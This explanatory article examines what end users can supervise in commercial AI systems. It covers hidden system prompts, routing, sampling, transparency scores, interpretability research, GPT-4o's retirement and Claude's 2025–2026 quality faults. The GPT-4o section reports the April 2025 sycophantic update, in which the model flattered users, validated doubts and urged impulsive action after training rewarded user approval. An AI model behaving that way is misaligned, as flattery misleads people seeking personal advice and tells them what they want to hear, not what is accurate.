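# What end users can and cannot supervise in a commercial AI system

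## What an end user can see and change

A commercial AI system is a product that one company builds and other people use, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or the driver-assistance software in a car. Most chatbots are built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A person who types a question into a chatbot sees the question and the answer. Nearly everything in between belongs to a company and runs on its computers, where the user cannot see it. What users can supervise matters because they bring medical, legal and professional questions to these products, and employers and lawmakers often expect somebody to monitor the results.

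A provider is a company that builds an AI system and offers it to others. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the system in its own work. An end user is a person who uses the finished product and had no part in building it. When a nurse consults a chatbot her hospital bought, the software company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer and the nurse is the end user.

*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act has similar definitions. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A self-employed translator who uses a chatbot for her work is therefore a deployer in law as well as an end user in the everyday sense, but she is only an end user when she plans a holiday with it.

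### Internals and outputs

The internals of a system are everything between input and output: the model, its training, any hidden instructions, and the software that routes requests. To supervise them, a person would have to see them at work, recognise when something had gone wrong, and be able to stop or correct it. To check an output, the user only has to compare it with something she knows or can look up.

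A traveller who asks a chatbot what an airline owes her for a cancelled flight can check the answer against the airline's published conditions, and if the two differ, she can decide not to rely on the chatbot. She cannot tell whether the mistake came from an outdated web page, a hidden instruction, a weaker model that happened to handle her request, or chance. If the answer is correct, she still has little evidence that the next one will be.

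Auditors of AI systems classify access by how much of the internals it reaches. Black-box access only allows sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access opens up the model and its training process. Grey-box access lies in between and may include, for example, documents and test procedures that a company shows under agreed conditions. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a company's own teams typically have white-box access, regulators have grey-box or white-box access, and trusted outside auditors have grey-box access. Independent researchers and ordinary users typically have black-box access. The paper still gives users a useful role, because people who rely on a product every day run into behaviour that controlled tests may never reveal.

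### One message, several layers

Suppose the traveller types, "The airline cancelled my flight last night. What does it owe me?" The app sends the model this message along with the earlier conversation, any files she attached, her preferences and, in some products, notes from previous chats. The system prompt comes before all of this. It is a set of instructions from the provider or deployer that the user does not usually see, and it may set the tone, supply today's date or rule out certain topics. In an airline's own chatbot, it might include an instruction to offer vouchers before cash.

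The next step is routing, the automatic choice of which model or server handles the request. For example, a provider may send easy questions to a cheaper model.

The chosen model then processes the text using its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are set during training and determine how the model responds. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model updates these lists, and the last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary.

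Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is a setting known as the temperature, the usual formula for the token's probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

With only two candidates, scored 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one comes up about 73 per cent of the time at *T* = 1 and about 88 per cent at *T* = 0.5. The software adds the drawn token to the text and repeats the calculation, often hundreds of times for one reply. Two people who send the same question can therefore receive different answers without any fault in the system.

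Filters are separate programs, some of them smaller AI models, that may block or replace text in the message, the reply or both. The model may also use a tool such as a web search. It writes text that the surrounding software recognises as a search request, the software runs the search, and the results become part of the model's next input. Some products display reasoning along with the final reply. The app presents this text as the model's thinking, but it is often a summary of a longer hidden text and may or may not accurately reflect the actual calculation.

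Vadlamani and colleagues note that modern AI systems rarely consist of a single model. A mistake in the answer the traveller received could have entered at any stage of the system and looked the same on her screen.

How much of this a person can see or change depends on how they access the model. Instead of an app, many businesses and developers use an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model. Others use their own hardware to run an open-weight model, whose weights the provider has published for download. The table shows the usual arrangement, though individual products vary.

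| Layer | App user | API customer | Someone running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | Sees the screen, but not the full request. Can change messages, attachments and preferences. | Builds the app, so sees and sets the whole request it sends. | Sees and sets the whole request. |
| System prompt | Usually cannot see it. Can often add personal instructions. | Writes one. The provider may add hidden text. | Writes all of it. |
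| Routing | May see a model's name and have a menu to choose from. | Names the model, sometimes a dated version. Does not see the servers. | Chooses the model file and the machine. |
| Weights | Can neither see nor change them. | Cannot see them. Some providers offer extra training on the customer's data. | Can copy, examine and retrain them. |
| Sampling of words | Can ask for another reply, and little else. | Can adjust the temperature and similar settings where the provider allows it. | Sees every score and controls every setting. |
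| Filters | May see a refusal or warning, rarely the rule behind it. | Much the same, with some adjustable filters. Can add others. | Chooses which filters to run. Refusals that training put into the weights remain. |
| Tools | Often sees that a search ran. Can switch some tools off or refuse permission. | Chooses which tools to offer and sees the calls to its own. | Sees and controls every call. |
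| Reply | Sees the final text, and perhaps displayed reasoning. Can check or reject it. | Sees the text that the provider returns. Can check it automatically. | Sees all the text the model generates. |

Open weights give real independence. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) describes a medical model that researchers in Lausanne built with the Red Cross. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the software organisation Mozilla, called it "theirs to run, change, and keep". Capable open models also increasingly run on fairly modest hardware. But the weights are only part of the internals. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software.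 A Swiss public consortium did release its weights, data and training code, but Tech.eu describes this as unusual. Someone who uses an open-weight model through another company's website can see and change only what an app user can.

Four obstacles limit how well app users can supervise the system. Companies do not give them access to its internals, specialists can interpret only part of those internals, the system changes without users deciding that it should, and one person sees too few replies to tell a fault from bad luck.

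### What companies withhold

Much of the secrecy is commercial. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that AI companies have become more restrictive about their data and model designs to stay ahead of rivals. Companies also keep secrets for security. The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* gives the example of a spammer who learns which words a filter looks for and then avoids them, but it also warns that secrecy gives limited protection, because outsiders can learn a good deal about a model by querying it. Contracts also limit what people can find out. Terms of use commonly forbid customers to take a product apart, and a provider that licenses articles from a publisher may have agreed to keep the deal confidential. If the traveller asks the airline's chatbot for its system prompt, she will probably get a refusal or a text whose accuracy she cannot confirm.

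*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies make public about their foundation models, the large models on which many products are built. It uses 100 indicators, each of which a company either meets or does not. Of these, 34 cover how the model is made, including its training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and consequences. The 13 companies in the index were scored on their flagship models as of May 2025, and the average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

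Companies disclose least about their training data. They averaged 15 per cent on its size, make-up and availability, and eight of the 13 scored zero. They averaged 26 per cent on computing power and less than 30 per cent on usage and impact after release. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests on which it reports results, so customers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from questions that were in the training data. Companies did far better on acceptable-use policies, the rules that users have to follow, scoring 69 per cent.

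The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the comparison needs care because only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions and 55 were new. Stanford University (2025) also noted this change when it reported Meta's drop from 60 to 31. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that took part also tended to score higher; seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that a good score reflects disclosure, not the quality of the model.

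Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee a high transparency score. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek 32 points and Alibaba 26, although both release their flagship models openly. The kind of customer seems to matter more. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for information about a model because they take on its risks, whereas consumers can make less direct use of that information.

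*Transparency and Accountability* cites repeated findings that end users do not want technical details. But the chapter also describes a study of radiologists who were asked to trust an automated cancer-prognosis system. They wanted to know how it compared with human experts, which cases were difficult for it and what data it was trained on. The provider would have to disclose some information to answer these questions, but not the model's weights.

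### What specialists can read

Even with full disclosure, the traveller could not interpret the model's weights. A small model such as IBM's Granite 3 8B has about eight billion weights, and none of them is labelled. She could not find where a model stores what it has learned about airline compensation, and even a specialist would struggle to do so.

*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how researchers at the company, which makes Claude, looked inside the model for patterns of activity that make it more likely to use a particular word later. They measured how a small change at one layer of the network shifts the final word scores, and averaged that effect over a thousand prompts. With these averages, specialists can list the words that each layer's activity leans toward as the model runs.

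One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered 8. Partway through the calculation, the list contained "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6, so the spider pattern had helped produce the original answer.

This is a considerable achievement, but the readable patterns hold only a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind the announcement, adds that the lists are noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. In another experiment, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the readable patterns while Claude worked on a Spanish passage.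 Claude answered "French" when asked for the language but continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so anybody who had watched only the readable patterns would have predicted the wrong continuation.

Anthropic calls the method imperfect. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Repeating the work on Claude itself requires access that Anthropic does not give the public.

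### Changes and chance

Most people use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers, and the provider decides when to change it. A small firm might spend a week working out instructions that make a chatbot sort customer complaints correctly, then find that the same instructions give different results the next week. The provider may have replaced the weights, edited the system prompt, altered the routing, or begun storing the weights less precisely to save money (quantisation).

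All 13 companies in the index publish a change log. But Wan and colleagues found that six of them (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) do not disclose a versioning protocol, the rules for naming and retiring versions, and their customers may have trouble making sure they have the right version. Central updates do benefit users in one way, since a fix can reach everyone without any action on their part.

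Even a user who suspects a change has little evidence to confirm it. Suppose a chatbot answers one question in twenty wrongly and a faulty update doubles the rate. A user who asks ten questions after the update has a 35 per cent chance of seeing no errors. The chance of seeing exactly one error is 39 per cent, compared with 32 per cent before the update, so a single wrong answer is very weak evidence of a fault. Detecting the change reliably takes many more questions, asked under controlled conditions.

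The provider is better placed than any one user to notice a fault because it can look at many conversations together. Vadlamani and colleagues cite a figure of 18.9 million monthly Claude users in early 2026. A fault that affected one in a thousand of them would reach nearly 19,000 people, but most would know only about their own bad answer unless they shared their experiences publicly.

### What users still control

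Users decide what information to give the model. A traveller, for example, can supply facts it could not otherwise have, such as her route, her airline and the length of the delay. Users can also change settings, for example by switching off web search or the app's memory of earlier chats. Some can choose a version, either by keeping software on their own computer up to date or by pinning a version through an API. Version pinning means requesting one fixed, dated version of a model instead of the current one.

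Permissions matter most with an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as sending emails or deleting files. Users can restrict what the agent can access, and many agents show a permission prompt, a request to approve an action before the agent takes it.

Users can check a reply or action they can see against another source. Automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less closely the more often it has worked, makes this harder to keep up. Users can also report failures to the provider, to their employer or in public, which adds to a body of evidence that no single user has. Finally, they can stop using the system and do the task themselves, switch to a competitor, or run an open-weight model, whose file stays the same until they replace it.

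## GPT-4o in ChatGPT: user ratings, a reversed update and a retired model

GPT-4o is a language model that OpenAI added to its chatbot, ChatGPT, in May 2024. Over the next year the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, which users received automatically. One of these updates, in April 2025, caused the model to flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

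OpenAI published a short account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company trains and tests its updates. In a blog post with the same title, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the second account to the reports that engineers write after a service breaks down.

### The April 2025 update

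The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce the update beforehand, and it gave little detail in its release notes about what was different.

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, because many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

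Staff monitored the update and what users said about it for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which OpenAI says reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could make this change quickly because a system prompt is only text. ChatGPT users can add their own text through the custom instructions feature. Since OpenAI's edit helped, a user's request for blunter answers might have helped too. But she would first have had to notice the problem, and a user whose plan ChatGPT has just called excellent has little reason to look for a fault in the software.

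### How a thumbs-up becomes part of training

ChatGPT users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings can influence later versions of the model through reinforcement learning, a stage that follows training on large amounts of text and on examples of good answers. In this stage, the model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

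Each score combines several reward signals, which reflect, for example, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Users have not yet seen or rated the new replies, so developers usually train a second model on past ratings to predict which replies people would approve of. Its prediction becomes one of the signals.

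In simplified form, the total score for a reply *y* is

*R*(*y*) = *a*₁*r*₁(*y*) + *a*₂*r*₂(*y*) + …

where each *r* is the score from one signal and each *a* is the share of the total that the developers give to that signal.

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he will quit his job tomorrow and has no other work. Reply A congratulates him on his courage, and reply B asks how long his savings would last. In this invented example, the main reward signal is 0.4 for A and 0.7 for B, while the predicted user rating is 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. If the main signal has a weight of 75 per cent and the user rating 25 per cent, A scores 0.525 and B scores 0.65, so training favours the careful reply.

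If the developers then add another signal that rewards agreeable replies just as much, also at 25 per cent, the main signal's share falls to 50 per cent. A now scores 0.65 and B 0.60, so training favours the flattering reply, although B would still have scored higher if only one of the two signals had been added.

OpenAI gives a similar explanation for what went wrong. It had tested several changes separately, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the app's memory and fresher data, and each looked like an improvement. The company believes that combining them in one update weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the problem because people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed. It had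 seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI first blamed the update's problems on too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A user can rate a reply within seconds, but someone who quits a job on ChatGPT's advice may need months to find out whether the advice was good. By then, they are unlikely to change their rating.

OpenAI had collected the ratings for years, so Willison was surprised that it had apparently never used them this way before. But OpenAI's first account describes them as a normal part of how it teaches its models. The new element may have been this particular signal, or the weight OpenAI gave it.

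### Why OpenAI's tests missed the problem

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it offline on prepared sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch specifically measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Its safety tests focused mostly on malicious users and on high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.

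The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people prefer, and how they use the product. The people who tried the update seemed to like it, but much the same kind of evidence had gone into the new reward signal. A model that has learned to win immediate approval will tend to look better in a test that measures immediate approval.

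OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves, came closer to finding the fault. Some said this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable results from users. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision. Willison considers this the company's biggest mistake. However, the testers' doubts were vague, and their importance is easier to see in hindsight.

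Users therefore helped to cause the fault and to expose it. In a complaint, a user can describe a pattern, such as a chatbot that now praises every idea, and other people can compare it with their own experience, whereas a rating only records whether one person liked one reply. OpenAI monitored user feedback over the weekend and later thanked the people who had spoken up, but its accounts do not separate the effect of their complaints from that of its own monitoring.

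### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if users in an A/B test liked the model. It would also add tests for sycophancy, take its expert testers more seriously and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI also said users would be able to choose from several default personalities.

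Users can check whether OpenAI keeps its promises about announcements and settings, but they cannot easily check whether it now listens to its testers, because the app does not show launches that the company quietly cancels.

The evidence from later releases is mixed. OpenAI advertised its next major model, GPT-5, before releasing it in August 2025, and Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) says the new model was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. The Indian news outlet Mint reports that OpenAI cited user feedback about GPT-4o when it added more control over style and tone in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But OpenAI made another serious communication mistake when it released GPT-5.

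### The removal of GPT-4o in August 2025

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default, it also cut off most ChatGPT users' access to GPT-4o. Some depended on the older model for companionship or creative work, and GPT-5 seemed less warm to them. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, writing petitions and sharing their experiences.

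OpenAI relented and brought GPT-4o back as a legacy option, but only for paying customers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged that suddenly removing the old models had been a mistake, according to The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT is retiring some of its models ahead of Valentine’s Day*.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. Lai notes that earlier research had mostly dealt with dedicated companion apps and robots, so little was known about people who lose one model while the service continues. Some protesters relied on GPT-4o as a tool, Lai found, and others regarded it as an irreplaceable companion. Whether OpenAI had left them a choice also affected how they judged the change.

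In *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from 8 and 9 August. The Japanese posts were mostly about loss, while the English ones contained more anger, criticism and jokes. Both collections come from people who chose to post about the change, so they help explain the protest but cannot show how many ChatGPT users agreed with it.

### The study of 54,861 Reddit posts

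Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, Noah Castelo and two colleagues published a larger study, *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. They compared posts from the 30 days before a major change to each product with posts from the 30 days after.

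The changes were the launch of GPT-5 in ChatGPT and the sudden removal of erotic role-play from Replika in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. A language model classified the mood of each post and checked for references to loss or mental health. Two of the researchers checked 350 posts by hand, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026). The table combines results from the Harvard Gazette and Infobae.

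| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | None | OpenAI advertised the launch of GPT-5 |
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Next 30 days | Stayed high on 29 days | Peaked at once and fell faster, but stayed above the earlier level |
| Main emotions | Lasting sadness | Anger and surprise |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

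Posts that described losing a friend or partner were more than ten times as likely to mention mental health concerns as other posts.

The researchers also ran seven surveys with 1,452 people. In the main one, active Replika users compared the imagined loss of their AI companion with other losses, such as that of a pet, a car or a favourite app. They expected to mourn the companion more than anything except the pet. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, adds that they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by its loss than by the others. He takes this as evidence that the reaction is closer to grief than to ordinary dissatisfaction with a product. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships, so the Replika surveys are a poor guide to how a typical ChatGPT user would feel.

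The study measured the language in posts and did not diagnose anyone. People who post on Reddit are also more likely than average to be heavy users. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that some of the effect may come from personal circumstances, such as having few friends offline. The percentages are shares of posts, so part of the increase could come from unhappy users posting more often. The study also cannot show that advance notice made the reaction to GPT-5 milder, because the products and the changes were so different.

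*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 changes on 19 platforms, using other Reddit communities to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief increased immediately after the changes. Several of these reactions were worse when a change took away more of what had sustained the relationship, or when the company gave users less help with the transition, such as a way to export their data or continued access to the old version.

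Do and colleagues included a change only if it had already provoked a documented negative reaction or had ended users' access completely. Their results therefore cannot show how often an ordinary update causes distress.

Users may also perceive changes that the provider has not announced. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that members reported changes in their partners' personalities even when the model version stayed the same. The members had no reliable way to distinguish an unannounced change from chance variation in the responses.

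De Freitas recommends that companies avoid updates that change how warm a chatbot seems, introduce changes gradually and let people return to earlier versions. Some of this advice is hard to reconcile with the lesson of April 2025. A company that finds that its model flatters people should correct it, and some users will see the correction as a loss of warmth. Letting users choose a tone may help, as long as a friendly style does not make the model agree with everything again.

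### Retirement in February 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, o4-mini and some other models. This time users had two weeks' notice. Existing conversations would continue with GPT-5.2, by then the default.

OpenAI had reasonable grounds for retiring GPT-4o. It said that just 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used. Every model that stays in the app needs computing power, safety tests and repairs. OpenAI also said that it had used feedback about GPT-4o to improve the personality and creative abilities of its newer models. GPT-4o's sycophancy had also caused a lot of trouble.

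If the 0.1 per cent figure covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, it includes free users, who could not select GPT-4o, so the share among people with a choice must have been higher. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1 per cent of that would still be 500,000 people.

Mint reports that some users again campaigned for the model and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. One posted a screenshot of what appeared to be a hidden instruction for GPT-4o to reassure distressed users and present the newer models positively. Other users could not confirm from the app whether the screenshot was genuine.

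The protest did not prevent the shutdown. Complaints had been more effective in August 2025, when OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and at Replika in 2023. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how Replika restored erotic role-play the month after removing it, for people who had joined before February. Both companies had surprised many users at once. By February 2026 OpenAI had given notice and most people had moved to newer models, so it probably had less to fear from cancellations.

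A user who cancels and switches to another company's product cannot take GPT-4o with her. Some people tried to recreate what they had lost. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), which studied Reddit discussions about AI companions, found that posts about model changes jumped after the GPT-5 update and that discussion of technical methods grew over time. The topics included moving to other platforms and restoring a companion's personality.

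### What API customers can keep

The February retirement applied to the ChatGPT app. OpenAI said the models would remain available through its API for the time being, so businesses and developers who had built software on GPT-4o could keep using it.

The provider may later point a model's general name to a newer version, which changes the model for API customers who request it by that name. Customers who pin a specific version should keep the same weights until the provider withdraws it, so an update like the one in April 2025 would not reach them unless they chose to switch.

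Pinning gives a business time to prepare. The firm that uses a model to sort customer complaints, for example, can save several hundred complaints that its staff have sorted correctly. When a new version appears, the firm can run these complaints through both versions, compare the mistakes and adjust its instructions before switching. A ChatGPT user whose conversations move to GPT-5.2 on a fixed date can do very little of this.

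A pinned version keeps its faults, so a customer who had pinned a sycophantic model would still have it after the provider released a better one. The API might not give a former ChatGPT user the same companion, because the app used a custom version of GPT-4o. The user would also need other software to send requests, and would have to supply the instructions and memories that ChatGPT had added.

Even for a business, pinning a model gives only temporary protection. The provider decides how long to offer each version, and when it withdraws a pinned model, the firm must move to another one, even if it hasn't finished its tests.

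## Claude's quality faults in 2025 and 2026: what users noticed and what only the provider could find

Pinning a version keeps a model's weights the same, but an answer also depends on the servers that run the model and on the software around it. Anthropic's model Claude gave many users worse answers in August and September 2025, and again in March and April 2026. Anthropic blames faults in its servers and software for both declines. Its engineering report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers the first, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers the second. Both times, users noticed a problem weeks before the company could explain it.

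### Requests on the wrong servers

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it through its own apps and API and through the cloud services of Amazon and Google. It aims for the same quality everywhere, so users normally have no reason to wonder which chip their requests run on.

The first fault began on 5 August 2025. Anthropic had set up some servers for an upcoming feature that would let its Sonnet 4 model take in a million tokens at once. Its routing software mistakenly sent some shorter requests to these servers, which gave worse answers. This affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the mistake much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers.

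Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads, writes and runs code on a programmer's behalf. About 30 per cent of the people who used it during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of users was so much larger than the share of requests because a coding session involves many requests. If each request has an independent probability *p* of going astray, the chance that at least one of *n* requests does so is

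1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At 0.8 per cent, that chance reaches 30 per cent after 45 requests.

However, the real requests were not independent, because Anthropic's routing tends to send follow-up messages to the server that handled the earlier request. One programmer could therefore get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague with the same model and subscription got good ones. Starting a new conversation might have reached a properly configured server, but nobody outside Anthropic knew this was worth trying. Buying the same model from another company would have helped more. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and affected fewer than one request in 250,000 on Google's.

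### Two faults in the choice of words

Anthropic introduced two more faults in late August, both in the step where software draws the next token from the model's probabilities. One was a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the text. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, or a programmer an obvious syntax error in her code. This was the easiest of the three faults for users to recognise. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September, about a week after making it.

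The other fault could make Anthropic's software discard the most likely token. Before choosing a token, the software discards the very unlikely ones, typically keeping enough of the most likely tokens to make up 99 or 99.9 per cent of the probability. To do this it has to rank the tokens, which is complicated because Claude is too large for a single chip and the probabilities are spread across many. Anthropic used a shortcut that finds the top of the ranking quickly and should make mistakes only among the unlikely tokens. But an error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the shortcut return completely wrong results.

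Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 96 per cent as the next word after "The capital of France is". If the ranking omits "Paris", the software chooses among the words that share the remaining 4 per cent, and the answer might be "Lyon". The model's weights and the calculation of the probabilities would both still be correct.

Anthropic had run into a related problem in December 2024. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and gave different results for which token was most likely, so engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, without knowing that it had also been hiding the compiler error. That error appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

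Engineers confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. They reversed it in Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user complaints that fitted the fault. They never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

### Five weeks without an explanation

The first complaints, in early August, looked like ordinary variation in user feedback, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers did not immediately connect the increase to that day's traffic change, which had seemed routine. By then three faults were producing different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and many users were still getting normal answers.

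Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline. The company runs standard sets of questions, has engineers try out changes, and releases each change to a small group first. But Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so it could occasionally pick a wrong word and still pass a test.

Privacy rules slowed the search further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers may read conversations, especially if the user has not submitted them as feedback. The engineers knew that complaints were rising but could not simply open the conversations in which Claude had gone wrong. Most customers probably want this protection, since they give Claude their company's code and their private questions. But a user who presses the thumbs-down button, or types /bug in Claude Code, gives the engineers evidence they may have no other way to get.

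*Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, gave users their first explanation on 9 September. It listed the dates of two faults that the company had already fixed and thanked users for their detailed reports. By then, a user who had been having trouble with Claude since 5 August had spent five weeks not knowing whether to blame the model or her own instructions. Even an API customer who had pinned a dated version of Sonnet 4 could have received bad answers from a faulty server.

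### A lower default in March 2026

The second episode affected Claude Code, another Anthropic agent named Cowork, and a toolkit for building agents. Anthropic says its API was not affected.

Claude can write out reasoning before it replies or acts, and it generally does better work when it reasons for longer. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much it reasons. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it set the default to high. Some users complained that Claude then thought so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and that it used too much of their subscription allowance. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less waiting, so on 4 March the company made medium the default.

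Users of Claude Code could reverse this change themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a 6 March post in which Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, explained that anyone could choose high effort from a menu and that the program would remember the choice. Anthropic had announced the change in a dialog box. After people complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, Anthropic added a notice at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users kept medium effort.

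Some users presumably liked the faster replies. Others missed the change, including a programmer on the developers' forum Hacker News who learned of it only when the quality collapsed and lost perhaps a day's work. Even users who have read the notice cannot easily tell whether more reasoning would have helped with a failed task, so a bad result does not prompt them to check the setting. The provider's default therefore determines how the product works for most people, including many who would choose differently if they compared the settings.

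Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that Pro subscribers could not change the default effort level in Cowork or the Claude desktop app. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, after more customers had asked for it, and called the earlier decision to lower it the wrong trade-off.

### A bug that deleted earlier reasoning

On 26 March Anthropic released a change intended to make returning to an old session faster and cheaper. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can refer back to why, for example, it edited a file. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the change was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done what it did, and users saw it forget things,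 repeat itself and pick odd tools.

Anthropic thinks the same bug explains why some people used up their subscription allowance unusually fast. Claude Code saves money by reusing text that the servers have already processed, and the constant deletions made the servers process much of it again. A user would have seen the agent's forgetfulness and the shrinking allowance as two separate problems.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic describes stale sessions as a corner case, but some customers use them routinely. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he prompted more in them than in new ones. Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the bug, partly because an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most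 of their sessions. They took more than a week to find the cause.

Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April in version 2.1.101, and users could then remove it by installing that version or a later one. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists the changes in each release and gives a command for checking the installed version. Before the fix, starting a new session would have avoided the bug, provided the user did not leave that one idle too. Some users may have found this remedy by accident, since many people restart a program that misbehaves.

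### A limit of 25 words

The third change added two sentences to the system prompt. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tends to write at length, so the company told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a test) and no more than 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail.

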